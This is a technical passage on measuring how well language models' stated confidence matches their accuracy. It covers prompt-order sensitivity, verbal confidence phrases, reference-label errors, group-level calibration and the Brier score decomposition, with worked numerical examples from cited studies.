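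Common checks catch only some of these mistakes. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, inspected 50 random groups to see whether the replies in each were similar. This can reveal replies wrongly merged into one group, but not replies wrongly split between groups, because finding a split requires comparing groups. Even if all 50 groups pass, up to about 6% of all groups could still contain wrong merges. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) counts the prompts on which one group contains both a reply that matches the reference answer and one that doesn't. That check is automatic, but it also misses splits. A better check is to have a person judge random pairs of replies to the same question, some from the same group and some from different groups.

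### Wording, order and temperature

A deviation measured with one prompt reflects both the model and that prompt. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models read 189 interviews and fill in a depression questionnaire for each person, using the probabilities of the answer options. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" and D the opposite, changed the share of people that a model flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Running the same Qwen model in a compressed format with different software changed a median of 21% of the decisions. Lin's models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so larger models may be steadier.

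Newer models can still be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the study by Montero-Porras and colleagues, the prompt sometimes included a pre-filled choice that the model could change. The same model could put most of its probability on that choice under one wording and almost none under another. One wording was "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want". The wording that generally had the weakest effect included the phrase "select whatever number you prefer".

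Temperature changes the answer distribution in a predictable way when the answer is one token. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1 gives them 0.77 and 0.23 at temperature 0.7, and 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. If agreement among samples is calibrated at temperature 1, it will be overconfident by 0.07 on these questions at temperature 0.7. A report should therefore state the temperature.

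Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether confidence itself is stable. They applied ten ways of estimating it to 11 models on four sets of factual questions, and measured three properties:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across ten wordings of the instructions.
- Stability is the same calculation for sampled answers that have the same meaning.
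- Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

On the SciQ and PopQA datasets, every method averaged at least 0.89 for robustness and at least 0.92 for stability, but sensitivity was never above 0.25. Most methods gave nearly the same confidence to an answer and to one that contradicted it.

The high robustness is compatible with Lin's results because Xia and colleagues compared only the wordings that led to the same answer as the default prompt. For example, they excluded a rewording if it changed the answer from Paris to Lyon. They also left out agreement among samples, because their measures themselves need several samples. Their results therefore show that most estimates of confidence in a given answer are stable, but they don't show whether the answer distribution is stable.

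To check the distribution, an evaluator can run several wordings and every order of the options, then calculate the TV between the resulting distributions for each question. If this TV is as large as the deviation from the ideal, the score gives little information about the model apart from the prompt. The evaluator should do this before averaging, because averaging can hide order bias. Cruz and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the possible orders, which is sensible for removing order bias from a prediction but not for testing for it. For example, if a model always gives 0.90 to whichever side of a fair coin is listed first, its average over both orders is 0.50, a deviation of zero, even though its answer to each prompt deviates by 0.40.

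### Confidence in words

Models and people often express confidence in phrases such as "likely". If a model is right on 70% of the answers it calls likely, an evaluator who takes the word to mean 80% will find the model overconfident by 10 percentage points, while one who takes it to mean 60% will find the model underconfident by the same amount.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, avoid choosing a single number by treating each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. They take the distributions from surveys, such as one that asked radiologists what the phrases in their reports mean. "High confidence" might cover 80% to 100%, and "maybe" might be a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetrical hump around 50% whose density at x is 6x(1 − x). Each answer then counts partly in every bin. With five equal bins, an answer marked "maybe" adds these fractions:

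| Bin | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the answer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The evaluator uses the fractions as weights when calculating each bin's accuracy and average confidence, then works out the expected calibration error (ECE) as usual. This captures more of the phrase's meaning but makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose a radiologist says "maybe" about every case and half the cases turn out positive. If the evaluator treats "maybe" as 50%, the ECE is zero. If the evaluator uses the distribution instead, the share of positive cases is 50% in every bin, including the lowest one, where the average confidence is 13%. The ECE is then 0.17, entirely because the word is vague. The effect is smaller for someone who also uses stronger and weaker phrases, because those cases bring accuracy in the outer bins closer to average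 confidence. These scores are therefore only comparable between speakers who use a similar set of phrases.

A single phrase can also mean different things in different sentences. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a Beta(α, β) distribution to the confidence that readers perceive in a whole statement. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average perceived confidence, and the sum α + β measures how closely the readers agree. Language models can replace the human readers, but their level of agreement may differ from that of real people.

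Yeh and colleagues also propose a score for single statements, the Faithfulness Divergence. Once they know whether a statement was right, they add 1 to α if it was or to β if it wasn't. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new distribution to the old one, multiplied by α + β. Confident false statements on which the readers agreed scored 2.93 on average, while less confident ones with much less agreement scored 0.49.

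However, this score can reward unclear writing, because it falls towards zero as agreement does. For a statement with a perceived confidence of 50%, the score is 0.48 if α + β is 10 but only 0.31 if α + β is 1, whether the statement is right or wrong. Yeh and colleagues keep the agreement fixed when they correct a model's confidence, so their correction doesn't lower the score in this way, but a model trained directly on the score might learn to write less clearly.

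The simplest check is to list how often the model used each confidence phrase and how often those answers were right, without converting the phrases to probabilities. If "almost certain" answers are right less often than "likely" ones, there is a problem whatever exact probabilities the phrases stand for. To get a single score, the evaluator can convert each phrase twice, using a low and a high probability, and see whether the conclusion changes.

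### Errors in the reference answers

Wrong labels do the most damage at high confidence. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the labels are wrong, and a wrong label turns a right mark into a wrong one and vice versa. If the true accuracy is a and the share of wrong labels is e, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent deviation |
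|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.02 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.045 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 0.049 |

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is calibrated at 99% confidence appears to be wrong 5.9% of the time, almost six times its true error rate of 1%. The result is nearly the same for open questions, where a wrong label rarely matches a wrong answer. Label errors can also hide a real deviation. A model that states 95% confidence and is always right is underconfident by 0.05, but its measured accuracy is 95% and its measured deviation is zero.

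Checking for label errors takes little work. Out of 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, about 59 would be labelled wrong, and about 50 of those labels would be mistaken. Rereading the 59 answers and correcting their labels would remove nearly all of the apparent calibration error. The evaluator should also reread a sample of the answers labelled right, because correcting errors in only one direction makes the model look too good.

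The calculation assumes that label errors are independent of the model's own mistakes. This is doubtful when another language model marks the answers. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o both to judge whether answers were correct and as one of the models tested, and they acknowledge that a judge may introduce its own biases. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its answers at 99% confidence, and the judge makes the same mistake on half of the wrong answers. The judge would mark 95% as right, and the measured deviation would be 0.04 instead of 0.09. An evaluator can look for this problem by comparing the judge's marks with a person's, especially on confident answers.

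Sometimes the reference is uncertain, as when a radiologist's report says only "likely pneumonia". Wang, Lam and colleagues replace the missing label with the share of the phrase's probability distribution that lies above 50%. This suits a test of whether pneumonia is more likely than not, but it exaggerates how often pneumonia is present. If the phrase means about 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the share above 50% is 0.97. The mean of 0.70 would be a better label for estimating how many patients have pneumonia.

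### Questions unlike those in the test

Calibration is always defined for a particular population of questions. Cruz and colleagues told each model that the data came from a 2018 survey of US residents, because one set of probabilities can't in general be calibrated for two populations at once. If users' questions differ from the test questions, even a correct score may not apply to them.

A correction estimated on one set of data may not suit another. Lin measured how much each model overrated depression in the original interviews and subtracted that amount from its ratings of 86 new ones. The new interviews came from the same laboratory but used an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. The correction lowered the median share of people flagged from 51% to 23%, well below the 34% who had reported enough symptoms to be flagged. Lin got closer, flagging 37%, by reusing the thresholds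 at which the share flagged in the original interviews had matched the share of positive cases.

Errors can also cancel between groups of questions, as in the earlier example of famous and obscure people. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, propose a stricter definition that prevents this. A model is QA-calibrated if, for every confidence level c and every group g,

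P(answer is correct | confidence level = c, group = g) = c.

They illustrate it with four equally common pairs of questions and answers, all with a confidence of 0.80.

| Group | Chances of being right | Accuracy | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 65% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 95% | 0.15 |
| Both together | | 80% | 0 |

The ordinary ECE is zero, but the QA-calibration error, which averages the deviations within groups, is 0.15. The model is overconfident for someone who asks only the first kind of question and underconfident for someone who asks only the second.

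The groups can be subjects that an evaluator picks by hand, but Manggala and colleagues form them automatically. A small language model turns each question-and-answer pair into a list of 768 numbers, and a program repeatedly splits the pairs, using one of those numbers each time, so that similar pairs end up together. With no splits, the measure is the ordinary ECE. Manggala and colleagues then replace each confidence with the accuracy of similar answers in the same group, and report that this family of methods improved QA-calibration by around 10% to 40%.

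Finer groups reveal more errors but, like narrower bins, also add noise. The earlier simulation test still works as long as the evaluator uses the same groups in every simulation. Groups formed automatically have no names, so they can show that errors are cancelling out without showing a user which answers to distrust.

For decisions about people, the evaluator should also choose groups by hand. Cruz and colleagues found that Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. These were the worst cases among the models they tested, and some base models erred in the other direction. An overall ECE would not show which group the errors affect.

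### Calibration without knowledge

A model that always reports its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, so minimising the ECE can favour uninformative reports. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of question, with a 90% chance of being right on one and 50% on the other. Reporting 90% and 50% gives an ECE of zero, and so does reporting 70% every time. On a finite test, always reporting 70% may have a lower ECE, because chance adds least to the ECE when all the answers fall in a single bin.

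A proper scoring rule doesn't have this weakness, because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If it is strictly proper, no other report does as well. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)². If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports c, the expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)².

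The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when c = q. Across the two kinds of question, the accurate report has an expected Brier score of 0.17 and the constant report 0.21. Some other penalties reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and result, the best report for any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right is 100%.

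The Brier score has three parts. If w is the share of answers at level c, a is their accuracy and ā is the model's overall accuracy, then

Brier = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level is from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the score. The last part depends only on the overall accuracy.

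A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why these parts need separating. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty, simulated ten answers to each, and tried four ways of setting the confidence. The next table also lists the two parts of the score, calculated from their set-up. The last part is 0.25 in every row because half of the answers are right.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
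|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's chance of a right answer | 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A random 0 or 1, weighted by that chance | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first three methods have nearly the same ECE, although one has full information about the answers and another has none. The Brier score and AUROC both rank these three correctly, but they rank the last two methods differently because the random method has some resolution but is badly calibrated.

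Model B from the earlier comparison shows the same conflict. Its Brier score of 0.152 is 0.014 for miscalibration, minus 0.034 for resolution, plus 0.172 for uncertainty in the outcomes. Reporting 78% for every answer would remove the first two terms and worsen the score to 0.172, because the loss in resolution would be larger than the gain in calibration.

On the science questions of SciQ, Xia and colleagues found that a score based on the model's attention had an ECE of only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance. SAPLMA, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the end of its answer, had an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.75. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would choose the attention score. SAPLMA is probably the better starting point, because an evaluator can correct its calibration with some labelled answers, while rescaling can't add information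 that the attention score lacks.

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee better ranking, even between two answer formats for the same model. In their income test, Cruz and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini when they read its confidence from the option letters and 0.05 when they asked it for a number. Yet the confidence read from the letters ranked people slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.83.

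The last part of the Brier score favours accurate models. A model that always reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores 0.048, well below the 0.17 of the second method in the table, although its confidence has no resolution. To compare models with different accuracy, an evaluator should report the parts separately.

Confidence scores can have good resolution across questions entirely because they separate easy questions from hard ones. The second method in the table gives every answer to a question the same confidence, so it can't help a user choose between two conflicting answers. P(IK), which uses only the question, has the same limitation. On SciQ, it had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.68, but a sensitivity of 0.00. An evaluator whose system chooses among several answers should therefore also calculate the AUROC within each question, comparing right answers only with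 wrong answers to the same question.
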